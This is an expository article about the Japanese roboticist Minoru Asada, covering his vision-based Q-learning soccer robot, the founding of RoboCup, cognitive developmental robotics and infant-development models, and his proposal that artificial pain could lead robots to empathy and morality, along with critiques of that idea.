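# Minoru Asada on developmental robotics, artificial consciousness and robot ethics

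## From robot vision to robot soccer, 1982–2000

Minoru Asada (born 1953) is a Japanese roboticist who has spent nearly all of his career in Osaka. He helped found RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, and started cognitive developmental robotics, in which researchers reproduce the development of human abilities in simulations and real robots to try to explain it. Throughout his work he has asked whether a machine can acquire a mind by developing one, roughly as a child does. In the 1990s his robots learned to put a ball into a goal. Since 2018 he has argued that a robot able to feel pain could come to share others' pain and build a morality on that.

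Physical embodiment is the claim that a body acting in the world shapes what a mind can perceive, learn and become. Embodiment and social interaction are the core idea of Asada's research programme, according to *Minoru Asada*, his profile at CiNet, a neuroscience centre in Osaka. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of a burnt hand, as opposed to the reflex that pulls the hand away. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and may bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, so a robot might in principle become one without the other.

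Asada earned all his degrees at Osaka University, finishing with a doctorate in control engineering in 1982, and then turned to computer vision. Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Minoru Asada* dates his one long stay abroad, at the University of Maryland's Center for Automation Research, to August 1986 through October 1987. He became a full professor at Osaka in April 1995, and from 2005 he directed ERATO Asada Synergistic Intelligence, a large state-funded project. Profiles differ on his current posts. CiNet's, whose newest entry dates from 2023, lists him as vice-president of the International Professional University of Technology in Osaka, specially appointed professor at Osaka University and visiting professor at Chubu University. GESDA's *Minoru Asada* (2025) still lists his earlier professorship at Osaka.

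### A robot that learned to shoot

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which action in each situation brings the most reward over time. In the early 1990s, most work on it took place in simulated grid worlds where the learner's exact position was always available to it. Among the few exceptions, Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell had trained a real robot to push boxes, but it had only bumpers and sonar, so it could not aim at anything far away. Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996), in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave their robot a camera and a distant target. The robot was a radio-controlled vehicle about 45 centimetres long, carrying a Sony camcorder with a 36-degree view. It had to get a ball into a goal without any information about the size of the goal, the weight of the ball, the optics of the camera or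 the mechanics of its own wheels.

The learning method needs a finite list of situations, or states, so the group reduced each camera image to a few coarse judgements. The ball could be at the left, centre or right of the picture and look small, medium or large, which makes 9 possibilities. The goal had the same two properties plus an orientation (facing left, front or right), which makes 27. The group also gave both the ball and the goal two out-of-view states, "lost to the left" and "lost to the right", because in early simulations a robot with a single "lost" state wandered at random. This made 11 possibilities for the ball and 29 for the goal, or 319 states in total. Each of the robot's two motors could run forward, stop or run backward, which gave it 9 possible actions.

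The robot received a reward of 1 when the ball went in and 0 at every other moment. A reward for getting closer would have sped up the learning, but the group feared that it would trap the robot in behaviour that looked good locally and never scored. To connect a rare reward with the many actions leading up to it, they used Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins had published in 1989. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action, and corrects the number after each action:

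Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state the robot was in, and a is the action it took. Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The reward just received is r, the new state is s′, and "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest estimate among the nine actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

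Suppose that every Q-value starts at 0, that γ is 0.8 (the value used for the shooting task) and that α is 0.25 (the value the paper gives for a smaller test). The robot is close to the goal with the ball in front of it, drives forward and scores, earning a reward of 1. The attempt ends there, so there is no future reward to add, and the entry for "forward" in that state becomes 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. On a later attempt the robot starts one state further back and drives forward into the state it has already learned about. It gets no reward for this step, but the entry for "forward" in the more distant state still rises to 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (0 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.05. Value spreads back from the goal one state at a time, until the right action has the highest Q-value even in states far up the field. The discount γ also affects how the robot plays. With γ at 0.999 the simulated robot took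 many steps to make sure of its shot, and with γ at 0.6 it shot at once.

This scheme worked poorly with camera images. An object far away hardly changes in the image when the robot moves, so the state "the goal is far" covered a large part of the field. At top speed the robot travelled less than four centimetres between video frames, so driving forward usually left it in the same state and only occasionally took it into "medium". Because the same action in the same state had such different outcomes, the learning did not converge. Asada and colleagues called this the state-action deviation problem. To fix it, they redefined an action as one motor command repeated until the state changed, and the robot updated its table only then. The number of repetitions did not enter the calculation, so the reward was discounted no more for a long drive across the far half of the field than for a short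 nudge near the goal.

A second difficulty was that an untrained robot almost never scores. When the group started the simulated robot from arbitrary positions, it kept running off the field, and learning had not converged after a week of computing on a workstation. They then started the robot where it was likely to succeed and moved the starting point back as it improved, a method they called learning from easy missions. For example, suppose a chain of k states leads to the goal, with m equally likely actions in each state. In the worst case, starting from the far end takes m^k + m^(k−1) + … + m trials before every state has a useful value, while starting next to the goal and working backwards takes m × k. With four actions and five states, that is 1,364 trials against 20.

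The real task has no such neat chain, but a rough order of difficulty was enough. The robot started first from positions where the goal looked large, then medium, then small. The program moved to the next set of positions when the highest Q-values in the states it was tracking had almost stopped changing. These shifts came after about 1.5 million and 4.7 million time steps. A million steps would take nine hours in the real world, which is why the learning happened in simulation. Even a robot that started only from the easiest positions ended up performing far better than one that started anywhere.

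The learned policy scored in 78.5% of simulated attempts and in about 60% of almost 100 attempts on the real robot. The real ball was slightly lopsided and rolled off in odd directions, and radio noise spoiled the images, so the robot identified its state completely correctly only about 60% of the time. The physical robot executed a table that the simulation had filled in and did no learning of its own, so its scoring rate measures how well a policy learned in simulation works with a real camera and ball.

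Conventional programming did as well as the learned policy or better. A controller with two hand-designed steering rules scored in 98.6% of simulated attempts, though it needed 73 steps on average against 57 for the learned policy. A short list of if-then rules, written by a student who had watched the simulation for a long time, scored about as often as the learned policy and took about 10% fewer steps. Asada and colleagues acknowledged these results but argued that the small gap was encouraging, since the learner had needed neither the measurements nor the student. The learner also had almost no memory, so it could not score when it stood between the ball and the goal.

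The designers still supplied much of the structure. They painted the ball red and the goal blue, chose size and position as the image features that mattered, and told the program which starting situations were easy. Within this structure, the program learned a table of 2,871 numbers. The paper calls constructing the state space its "most serious and important problem" and says that, ideally, the agent should build its states from its own sensing and experience. Asada's later work on development starts from this problem.

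### Why soccer

Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia suggested soccer-playing robots in a 1992 paper. Independently, a group of Japanese researchers met in Tokyo that October to look for a grand challenge for artificial intelligence, and later studied whether soccer would be suitable. According to RoboCup's own history, Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided in June 1993 to launch a "Robot J-League", named after Japan's new professional league. Within a month, so many researchers abroad had asked to join that the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative. Asada's laboratory was already building soccer robots.

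Kitano, Asada and colleagues set out the founders' reasons in their paper *RoboCup*. They admitted that a robot soccer team has little economic or social value in itself. They compared it with the Apollo programme, which also had little direct return but produced substantial technology, and called such an effort a landmark project. They also wanted a standard problem, a common task for comparing rival methods. Chess had filled that role for decades, and IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov. In chess, the board stays still while a player thinks, both sides see everything, the input is already symbolic, and one player controls all the pieces on a side. A soccer robot has to act in real time on partial, noisy sensor readings, and it shares control of the team with other robots.

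The first tournament took place in Nagoya in 1997. *RoboCup-97* (Noda, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reports 10 real-robot teams and 29 simulation teams. Asada's laboratory team, Osaka's Trackies, shared the middle-size title with the University of Southern California's Dreamteam. The standard of play was low. Asada remembered one robot that stood like a statue and another that kept hitting the wall (interview with Ferrein and Steinbauer, 2016, *Looking Back on 20 Years of RoboCup*). When reporters asked him when the game would start, he had to tell them that it already had. Asada became founding vice-president of the RoboCup Federation in 1998 and was its president from 2002 to 2008.

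Ferrein and Steinbauer asked Asada about the complaint that RoboCup is not serious research. He answered that before the competition each researcher chose a private task and reported success on it, and nobody else could check. A public match exposes a robot that works only in its own laboratory. He added that without soccer his group would probably not have found its problems in vision-based and multi-robot learning. This is a fair defence of RoboCup as a test of whole systems. A match result is less useful for judging which part of a system deserves the credit, and the 1996 paper is more informative about that because it compares three ways to solve one task.

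### The 2050 goal

Kitano and colleagues described the ultimate goal as a robot team that could beat Brazil's World Cup team, and expected it to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries". RoboCup's stated goal is now for humanoid robots to beat the human world champions by 2050. Asada told Ferrein and Steinbauer that the process mattered more than the date and that one generation would probably not be enough, which was a reason for creating a junior league. He thought robots still needed soft skin and flexible actuators, could not run, jump or head a ball well enough, and perceived the world far less well than people do.

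Asada (2020) returned to the subject in June 2020 in *Virtual RoboCup Humanoid Open Workshops*, presenting a review of the competition he had written with the roboticist Oskar von Stryk. Among the remaining challenges, they singled out the design of robot platforms and the evaluation of games. In the same talk, Asada described his own project on soft bodies for future humanoids and low-energy processing. RoboCup's humanoid league had meanwhile given up its long-term timetable for rule changes, after critics objected that research moves by breakthroughs, not on a schedule. In *The human in the loop*, Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), including von Stryk, took up the problem of robots sharing a field with people, a part of the goal that matches between robots do not address.

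Humanoid play has improved quickly since then. In July 2025, in Brazil, Tsinghua University's Hephaestus beat China Agricultural University 5–3 in the adult-size final, which CGTN (2025) reported as the first Chinese title in the tournament's history. Hephaestus won again in Incheon, South Korea, in July 2026, in what was now the large division. Smith (2026), in *#RoboCup2026*, lists Wuhan University's Invic as the winner of the small division and Bremen's B-Human as the winner of the middle one. After the official competition, B-Human beat HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4–0 in a one-half exhibition, the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the match a major milestone on the way to 2050.

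According to DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026), every team in the middle division used movements trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. In 1996 Asada's group could find very few real robots that used reinforcement learning, so their choice of method, at least, has proved successful. Teams increasingly buy their robots instead of building them. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reports that 38 of 59 humanoid teams used machines from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics, and calls the gap to human players "still huge". None of these results came from playing against humans, so they are little help in judging how far off that match is.

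### The body and the other players

Asada's own interest had moved on long before. *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge* (Asada, Stone and colleagues, 1997), a programme written for the first tournament, uses soccer to explain what having a body means. Sensing and acting are tightly coupled, and an agent with limited memory and computing power has to simplify both in a way that depends on its body and experience. The result is a subjective picture of the world, which the agent can test only by acting. The shooting robot's 319 states were such a picture, but people had designed them.

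The same paper sketches how a robot might begin to tell itself from others. When the robot moves, the image of a wall or of its own body changes directly with its motor commands, so it can group these things together as itself and its stationary surroundings. The movements of other players look like noise at first, and only later can the robot find the more complicated correlations that mark a teammate or an opponent. No experiment in the paper tests this idea. By 2016 Asada was describing cognitive developmental robotics as "born from my RoboCup experience".

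## Robots as models of infant development and empathy, 2001–2016

Asada next proposed letting a robot build its picture of the world gradually, as an infant does, instead of giving it a list of situations as he had with the shooting robot. He presented this approach as cognitive developmental robotics in a 2001 paper with Karl MacDorman, Hiroshi Ishiguro and Yasuo Kuniyoshi. In 2009 he and seven colleagues published a long survey of the work that had followed.

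The programme has two aims: to understand how human abilities develop, and to design humanoid robots that can live alongside people. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's summary, *Cognitive Developmental Robotics Approach*, researchers know so little about higher mental abilities that programming one directly builds in a shallow understanding of it. Asada proposed starting with simpler abilities and studying how the higher ones develop from them. A good account of development would then also explain how to build robots.

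The programme's two core ideas are physical embodiment and social interaction. Embodiment matters most at the start of life, when contact with the physical world gives a fetus or young infant a sense of its own body and, later, the knowledge that hidden objects still exist. Social interaction matters more as the child begins to follow another person's gaze, imitate, empathise and talk. Caregivers help the child do things it cannot yet manage alone, which psychologists call scaffolding. Researchers therefore have to design both the robot and its surroundings, including how people treat it.

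### What a working model can show

The researchers turn a hypothesis from neuroscience or psychology into a computational model. They simulate whatever they cannot build, such as a growing body, then test the model on robots, animals or people and revise it. They also use robots in psychological experiments, because a robot can repeat a behaviour exactly for every participant.

Researchers can also use robots to make comparisons that are impossible with children. Psychologists have suggested that infants' poor eyesight and short memory help them learn, but every infant has these limits, so there is no comparison group without them. Kawai, Nagai and Asada (2012), in *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning*, point out that a modeller can train one robot with the limits and another without.

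If the robot acquires the ability, the mechanism is sufficient to produce it, at least with that body, training and set of assumptions. Infants may acquire it another way, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model becomes evidence about infants only when psychologists test one of its predictions, such as the order in which abilities appear, and find it correct. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the theory may be wrong or the modeller may have chosen a bad parameter.

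### The Asada Synergistic Intelligence Project

The agency's ERATO scheme paid for this project. The papers in JST's *発表論文一覧* (the project's publication list) point to four groups. Koh Hosoda worked on bodies with artificial muscles and skeletons, and Kuniyoshi on development from the first movements in the womb to the foundations of social life. Ishiguro studied social behaviour and built humanoid robots for the project, and Toshio Inui looked for the brain mechanisms. Inui's group also charted infant milestones month by month, which modellers can compare with a robot's. On JST's chart, imitation begins at about 10 months and make-believe play at 12.

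The child robots included M3-Neony, an infant-like humanoid with 22 joints and a camera in each eye, and Affetto, which has the realistic face of a one- to two-year-old. Hisashi Ishihara, Yuichiro Yoshikawa and Asada designed Affetto to study attachment between children and caregivers, for which a robot's appearance matters. Hosoda's group built a baby robot with muscles and a spine and studied how spinal posture affects the robot's motor development.

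Some of the most ambitious work was done in simulation. Hiroki Mori and Kuniyoshi modelled a fetus with 198 muscles and 198 neural oscillators, circuits that produce rhythmic signals. They placed it in a simulated womb, or on flat ground as a newborn, to see whether ordered movement would arise as its nerves, muscles and surroundings interacted. They later added a sense of touch, and reported that hand-to-face contact and coordinated leg movements could self-organise through experience in the womb.

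In the project's work on speech, Ishihara, Asada and colleagues modelled an infant and a caregiver who imitate each other's vowels. In the model, the caregiver's expectations pull the infant's sounds towards those of the adult language. In 2010 they tested the idea with human speakers and reported that expectation does distort a person's imitation. This supports the model's assumption about caregivers, but leaves open whether the distortion helps real infants learn vowels.

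Sources differ on whether the project ended in 2011 or 2012. JST's list of papers runs to 2012, but papers often appear after funding ends, so the list does not settle the date. Asada was already lecturing on the project's results and its future in 2011, and a new five-year grant for "constructive developmental science" began in 2012.

Asada also wrote a book during the project, *ロボットという思想* (roughly, "The Robot as an Idea"), which NHK Publishing brought out in 2010. Its subtitle is about tackling the riddles of the brain and intelligence. This matches the programme's first aim, in which the robot is a way to think about minds as well as a useful machine.

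### Blurred vision and the mirror neuron system

To imitate someone, an infant has to connect a movement it sees with a movement it can make. The mirror neuron system (MNS) consists of brain circuits that are active both when an individual performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers first recorded such neurons in macaque monkeys. An infant never sees its own body the way it sees other people's, so it is not obvious how it comes to match their movements with its own.

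Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011), in *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, proposed that infants' poor eyesight helps a mirror neuron system develop. A young infant sees so coarsely that its own waving arm and its mother's look much the same, and it links this shared impression to the motor command for waving. When its vision sharpens, it can tell the two arms apart, but the sight of either remains linked to that command.

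The 2012 follow-up by Kawai and colleagues gives the design in detail. M3-Neony sat facing an experimenter, and both chose at random among six gestures: waving the right arm, the left arm or both, either vertically or horizontally. The robot saw only its own arms, but it saw the experimenter's whole upper body, and the experimenter responded two to three seconds late. The program turned each video into patterns of motion and then blurred them in direction, space and time. The blur gave each piece of motion a weight:

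weight = exp( −½ [ (z − z′) / (Z − (Z − 1)ψ) ]² )

Here z − z′ is the difference between two directions, positions or moments, and Z is the initial width of the blur, which is 180 degrees for directions. The maturational clock ψ runs from 0 for the youngest vision to 1 for mature vision. At ψ = 0, a movement 60 degrees away from a given direction still has about 95% of full weight, so the robot can hardly tell the two directions apart. At ψ = 1, the same movement has almost no weight. In the same way, the blur in time hides the experimenter's delay, and the blur in space hides the movements of the head and torso.

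The program grouped similar patterns into clusters. Whenever the robot made a gesture, the program strengthened the connection between that motor command and the cluster active at the time, and to a lesser extent the neighbouring clusters. This is Hebbian learning, in which things active together become connected. The clock advanced by one of its twenty-one stages whenever the number of clusters had stopped changing for a while. When a cluster split as vision sharpened, the new clusters inherited its connections.

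With mature vision from the start, the robot learned to connect its motor commands only with its own movements, but with developing vision it also learned to connect them with the experimenter's. When it then watched the experimenter wave both hands, first vertically and then horizontally, the matching motor commands became active. The learning ran offline on 120 sets of recorded visual data.

The experiment also shows why a model's success cannot establish which mechanism infants use. Kawai and colleagues compared their self-triggered clock with fixed timetables. Timetables that moved slowly at first and quickly later also worked well, though the self-triggered clock was faster and gave clearer connections. An infant might follow either kind of schedule. The starting assumption has some independent support, since five-month-olds have trouble telling a live image of themselves from one delayed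 by two seconds. However, the designers gave the robot and the human the same six gestures, so a good deal of similarity between self and other is built into the model.

Two older theories give different origins for the matching. Andrew Meltzoff holds that infants are born able to compare what they see others do with what they do themselves. Cecilia Heyes holds that they learn the match by association. The University of Oxford's *Where do mirror neurons come from?* summarises her view that a child often sees and performs the same action at about the same time, which strengthens the connections between the neurons involved. Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, argues that the robot model bridges the two theories. The model is closer to Heyes's theory because the robot learns every connection. But the experimenter copied the robot only by chance, so the robot had little of the matched experience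 that a simple association would need. The blur supplied the similarity that Meltzoff attributes to an inborn ability.

Researchers also dispute how much the mirror neuron system explains. Monkeys' mirror neurons respond to actions with a visible goal, such as grasping a piece of food. The human system seems to respond to aimless movements as well, though Asada (2014) acknowledges in *Towards Artificial Empathy* that this is still controversial. He suggests that human infants can have a system less tied to survival and more open to play because adults look after them. Critics such as the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok doubt that the system is the basis for understanding actions, because people with damage to their motor system can often still understand actions they can no longer perform.

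Asada also relies on the mirror system to explain the step from copying a movement to catching an emotion. He cites a lesion study in which damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with the human mirror system, impaired people's ability to share emotions. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex impaired the ability to work out what others think and feel. These findings support a role for mirror circuits in some forms of empathy but suggest that they cannot account for all of it.

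### Learning emotions from a caregiver

Adults often copy and exaggerate a baby's expressions, for example by making a very sad face when the baby starts to whimper. Psychologists call this kind of help intuitive parenting. Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007) used it in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting* to explain how a child could learn what other people's faces mean.

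Their robot had an internal state, represented as a point in a space devised by the psychologist James Russell. One axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from sleepy to aroused. Events moved the point, and the robot's facial expression changed to match. A caregiver copied or exaggerated the expression, and the robot used Hebbian learning to connect what it saw with the state it was in. After enough exchanges, seeing a happy face could put the robot into the corresponding state, which then appeared on its own face.

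In Asada's account, a caregiver's responses also turn broad feelings of pleasure and displeasure into finer ones. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but a caregiver responds to them with different facial expressions, which the child can use to tell them apart. The model depends on the caregiver's expression suiting the emotion. If an adult smiled every time the robot was in an unpleasant state, the robot would learn to associate smiles with unpleasantness. By contrast, the blurred-vision robot could learn from a partner who hardly ever copied it.

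Takato Horii studied emotion under Asada from 2013 to 2017. His doctoral thesis (Horii 2018) starts from the observation that the mechanisms by which human emotion develops are still unknown. In 2016 he, Nagai and Asada published a model that infers another person's emotion by simulating it. The model uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that compresses its inputs into a set of hidden features and can also run in reverse, generating inputs from the features. If the robot can hear a person's voice but cannot see their face, the network makes a first guess at the emotion from the voice, generates the facial signals that usually go with it, and uses these to improve its guess. The robot can also use the network to produce its own expressions.

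This network imitates better than a system that maps each observed expression directly onto a copy, because it can handle missing signals. But "simulation" here means completing a familiar pattern, which the network could do equally well whether or not the robot felt anything.

### From contagion to sympathy

*Towards Artificial Empathy* combines these pieces into one account of how empathy might develop. An earlier paper by Asada, Nagai and Ishihara (2012) had proposed three steps towards "artificial sympathy": physical embodiment, telling self from other, and social interaction. By 2014 Asada thought the 2012 paper's definitions of empathy and sympathy were too imprecise, so he borrowed more careful ones from neuroscience and arranged them in seven stages. These range from no distinction between self and other to emotions that depend on whose side someone is on.

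A small child who sees another child fall over and cry may at first start crying too. This is emotional contagion, which happens automatically and doesn't require any idea of whose distress it is or what caused it. In Asada's example from animal research, a mouse watches another mouse receive electric shocks along with a tone, and later freezes when it hears the tone, though it has never been shocked itself.

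Once the child can tell herself from others, she can feel the distress and know that it began with the boy who fell, which is emotional empathy. With cognitive empathy, she can also take his point of view and work out, for example, that he is upset because his friends ran on without him. Contagion and these two kinds of empathy make up the first four stages, and in all of them her emotional state matches his.

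At the fifth stage, sympathy or compassion, the child's emotion no longer matches the boy's. She understands that he is distressed, but she controls her own emotion and feels concern for him. At the sixth stage she can observe her own feelings as if they were someone else's. She might enjoy a sad story about a lonely boy while recognising its sadness. Asada illustrates this with people who enjoy sad music. At the seventh stage she divides people into groups. If the boy plays for a rival team, she may feel schadenfreude at his fall.

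Asada proposes synchronisation as the mechanism for all this. A baby first falls into rhythm with objects, for example by banging them. It then takes turns with a caregiver, which means holding back while the other person acts. Later it learns to stop synchronising with one partner and start with another, or to treat a block as a telephone in make-believe play. Asada suggests that children gain control over their emotions in parallel, first sharing other people's feelings, then learning to hold back from them, and finally becoming able to choose whose feelings to share.

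Working models covered only the early part of this path. Asada placed the blurred-vision robot in the range from the first stage to a point between the second and third. He saw the caregiver model as a step from emotional contagion to emotional empathy. For cognitive empathy, he could cite only models of taking another's viewpoint that did not include emotion. In one, Yasutake Takahashi, Asada and colleagues used reinforcement learning to let a robot recognise what someone else was doing. Like the shooting robot, it had already learned how valuable each situation was for reaching a goal. It then checked whether the demonstrator's situation was gaining value for a particular goal, so it did not need to reconstruct the exact path of the movement.

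Asada suggested brain regions that might be involved in sympathy, self-observation and group emotion, but offered no working model. He wrote that a model of the whole process "does not yet exist".

One objection is that a robot can recognise or imitate an emotion without sharing it. Asada accepts that the blurred-vision robot's development was imitative rather than empathic, but he considers it relevant because he thinks imitation and empathy are closely linked. Another robot described by Nagai helped a person without any model of their feelings or point of view. It had learned to push a toy car, and when a person tried to push one that was out of reach, the robot pushed it for them. It did so only because the person's failure had produced an error in its predictions, which the robot could reduce by acting. If the person had wanted to pull the car closer, the robot would have pulled it towards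 itself.

The caregiver model comes closer to empathy, because a face changes the robot's own internal state before the robot responds. It still does not meet the definition Asada adopted, which requires an empathiser to form an embodied representation of another's emotion and to be aware of what caused that emotion. The robot does not represent causes. Its internal state is a position on two axes that its designers supplied, and nothing in the model makes an unpleasant state bad for the robot.

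Asada recognised part of this problem. None of the models he had reviewed from his own programme included emotional states that come from the internal organs, and he thought a robot would need something like homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within safe limits. WAMOEBA, an earlier robot from Waseda University, had tied its emotional expressions to self-preservation, using simulated hormones and sensors that monitored its condition. But its designers had specified almost everything it did, which left it little room to develop a way of sharing emotions with people. Asada wanted a robot that had states that mattered to its own body and could learn that others had them too. He later turned to artificial pain as a way to achieve this.

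## Pain as a route to morality and consciousness, 2017–2025

Asada next proposed building a robot a nervous system for pain, to give it states that matter to its own body. The work began under a state grant that ran from October 2017 and funded research on legal personhood for robots. He set out the idea in a workshop paper, *Artificial Pain* (2018), and at greater length in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019). JST's journal archive also has a Japanese version, from a symposium on the philosophy of AI and robots.

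Asada's working hypothesis is that a pain nervous system is a key component in shaping a robot's conscious mind. In his proposal, engineers first embed such a system so that the robot can feel pain. As the robot develops a mirror neuron system, it comes to feel pain in others. It then develops emotional contagion, emotional empathy, cognitive empathy and sympathy, as in his earlier account of empathy. A "proto-morality", which Asada does not define, emerges from these. The robot could then be both a moral agent and a moral patient, which Asada describes as one of the "subjects to moral consideration".

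He later presented some of this more tentatively. In the abstract of his University of Maryland talk, *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind*, Asada (2023) still listed the pain system as a statement, but he now asked whether robots could use it to understand pain in others, and whether empathy and proto-morality could emerge. He said he had numbered the steps in order of his confidence in them.

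### The pain system he wants to copy

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and transmission of harmful stimuli, which need not involve felt pain. Its receptors and route to the brain are separate from those for ordinary touch. Following a standard neuroscience textbook, Asada says this route carries two kinds of information. Sensory information covers where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or stabs, and it ends in the somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body. Affective and motivational information covers the unpleasantness and the urge to make it stop, and it involves the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the amygdala. Asada calls these four regions the pain matrix.

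Signals also travel down from the brain through the midbrain to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, where they can weaken or strengthen the pain signals travelling up. According to the gate control theory, which Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed in 1965, activity in the large nerve fibres that respond to light touch also reduces how much of the pain signal gets through the dorsal horn. This would explain why rubbing a bumped elbow helps.

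Asada relies on a 2004 brain-imaging experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues to connect one individual's pain with another's. They studied people whose loved ones were in physical pain and found that empathy involved only the affective parts of the pain network, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. If the same holds for robots, a machine that registers only the place and force of a blow has only the sensory part of pain, which is not involved in empathy.

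### One blow, step by step

In Asada's block diagrams, if someone hits the robot on the forearm with a hammer, its touch and pain receptors both send signals to a counterpart of the somatosensory cortex, which works out where the blow landed and how hard it was. Only the pain signal continues to the counterparts of the amygdala, cingulate and insula, and puts the robot into an unpleasant emotional state. The robot also stores what it saw at the time, such as the hammer coming down.

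The robot then learns that pulling away prevents further pain and that rubbing the arm reduces the pain it already has. Rubbing helps because the touch signal inhibits the pain signal at the gate. Asada does not specify a learning rule, but reinforcement learning would be one candidate, with the drop in pain as the reward.

Later the robot sees a hammer hit a woman's forearm. The robot gets no sensory information about a blow from its own skin, but seeing her injury activates the affective part of its pain system through the mirror neuron system, and it recalls its own similar experience. It uses its own emotional state to estimate hers, remembers that rubbing helped, and rubs her arm.

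Asada writes that a robot could be a moral agent "if it can generate such behavior successfully", and that it may then have a right to moral treatment from others. He also suggests that this kind of agency could be a solution to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

Nobody has built this robot, and in 2019 Asada called generating moral behaviour "a story of fantasy". He lists as unsolved almost every technical step after the sensor responds: connecting the sensory side of pain to the affective side, recalling the experience on seeing someone else hurt, and producing suitable behaviour.

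### The sensor and the wincing child

Asada's group built a soft touch sensor, the work of Takumi Kawasetsu, Horii, Ishihara and Asada. A small cylinder of silicone rubber contains a disc of elastomer filled with iron particles, and underneath it are four flat spiral coils printed on a flexible circuit board. When something presses or drags on the rubber, the disc moves relative to the coils. Because iron affects magnetic fields, this changes each coil's inductance, the property that links its current to its magnetic field. The sensor can use the four changes to calculate the contact force in each of three directions.

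In the demonstration, a finger rubbed the sensor and a hammer struck it. The hammer produced a much sharper waveform that was easy to tell apart from the rub. Asada describes the sensor as acting as a touch receptor for the rub and a pain receptor for the blow. In the biology he wants to copy, touch and pain have different receptors and pathways. The robot uses a single device that measures force, and someone has to decide which waveforms count as painful.

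The group then connected touch sensors to Affetto, the child robot with a realistic face. Asada presented the result in Seattle in February 2020, as reported in Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*. Accounts differ on what made the robot wince. Gizmodo describes an electrical charge applied to the skin, while Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, describes touch pressure above a threshold. Sharkey's version fits the sensor better, and it fits Asada's explanation, quoted by DIGIT, that Affetto distinguishes soft touches from hard ones by the signals it detects.

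Other groups have built more of the early part of the sequence. Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin gave a robot arm an artificial nervous system that produces bursts of "pain" signals on contact, and the arm retreats from the object when the signals are strongest. They wanted robots that could work safely near people, and Asada points out that they did not consider empathy. Sharkey also describes a 2022 experiment by Feng and Zeng with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A black object hit the robot's arm while a camera recorded the scene, and the robot learned to connect the sight of the object with the impact. When the object appeared again, the robot could move out of the way. This learned connection is close to the visual memory in Asada's diagram, though it only protects the robot itself.

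### Detecting damage and feeling pain

Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California who studies feelings, told Science News that Affetto with these sensors was "along the lines of" a robot that smiles when you talk to it. He considered it a way for a machine to communicate with a person, which he said was "not the same thing" as a robot designed to compute some kind of internal experience.

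Asada's wording makes the difference between nociception and pain easy to miss. In his 2019 article, Asada introduces nociception as "the perception of pain", whereas the International Association for the Study of Pain treats the two as different phenomena and holds that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. Sharkey notes that people can feel pain in a lost limb, and that soldiers may not notice a serious wound at first.

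Asada's conference slides, *国際会議報告 ASSC27* (2024), include an experiment that also separates reflex from feeling. Researchers gave electric shocks to 36 healthy young adults at two points in the heartbeat. The reflex that pulls a limb away was harder to trigger while the heart was contracting, but participants rated the shocks as equally strong at both points, so the reflex would have been a poor measure of what they felt.

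The distinction creates a dilemma for the hypothesis. If the robot feels pain once engineers have installed the system, it already has phenomenal consciousness, so the later development of empathy cannot produce it. Development might still enrich that consciousness, for example by adding a sense of self. If the robot only detects damage, it has no felt pain to share, and "feeling pain in others" can mean only that seeing an injury activates the same circuit. Asada would need to say which he means and, if the robot only detects damage, what turns detection into feeling.

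Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who discusses Asada, suggests looking at how biologists study pain in animals. In one set of experiments, researchers injected some trout with bee venom or vinegar, and gave others harmless salt water or only handled them. The fish given venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress until the researchers gave them morphine. Some scientists still explain the results as reflexes. Other proposed signs of pain include rubbing or guarding a wound, avoiding a place where something painful happened, and accepting some pain to get something the animal wants.

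Asada's proposed robot would show at least one of these signs, since it rubs its arm. If it learned to do so, the rubbing would be better evidence than Affetto's wince, which depends on a threshold. But the tests are informative about animals partly because nobody designed the animals to pass them. If researchers switched off the robot's affective module and the rubbing stopped, much as morphine calmed the trout, they would only have confirmed that the robot works as they designed it.

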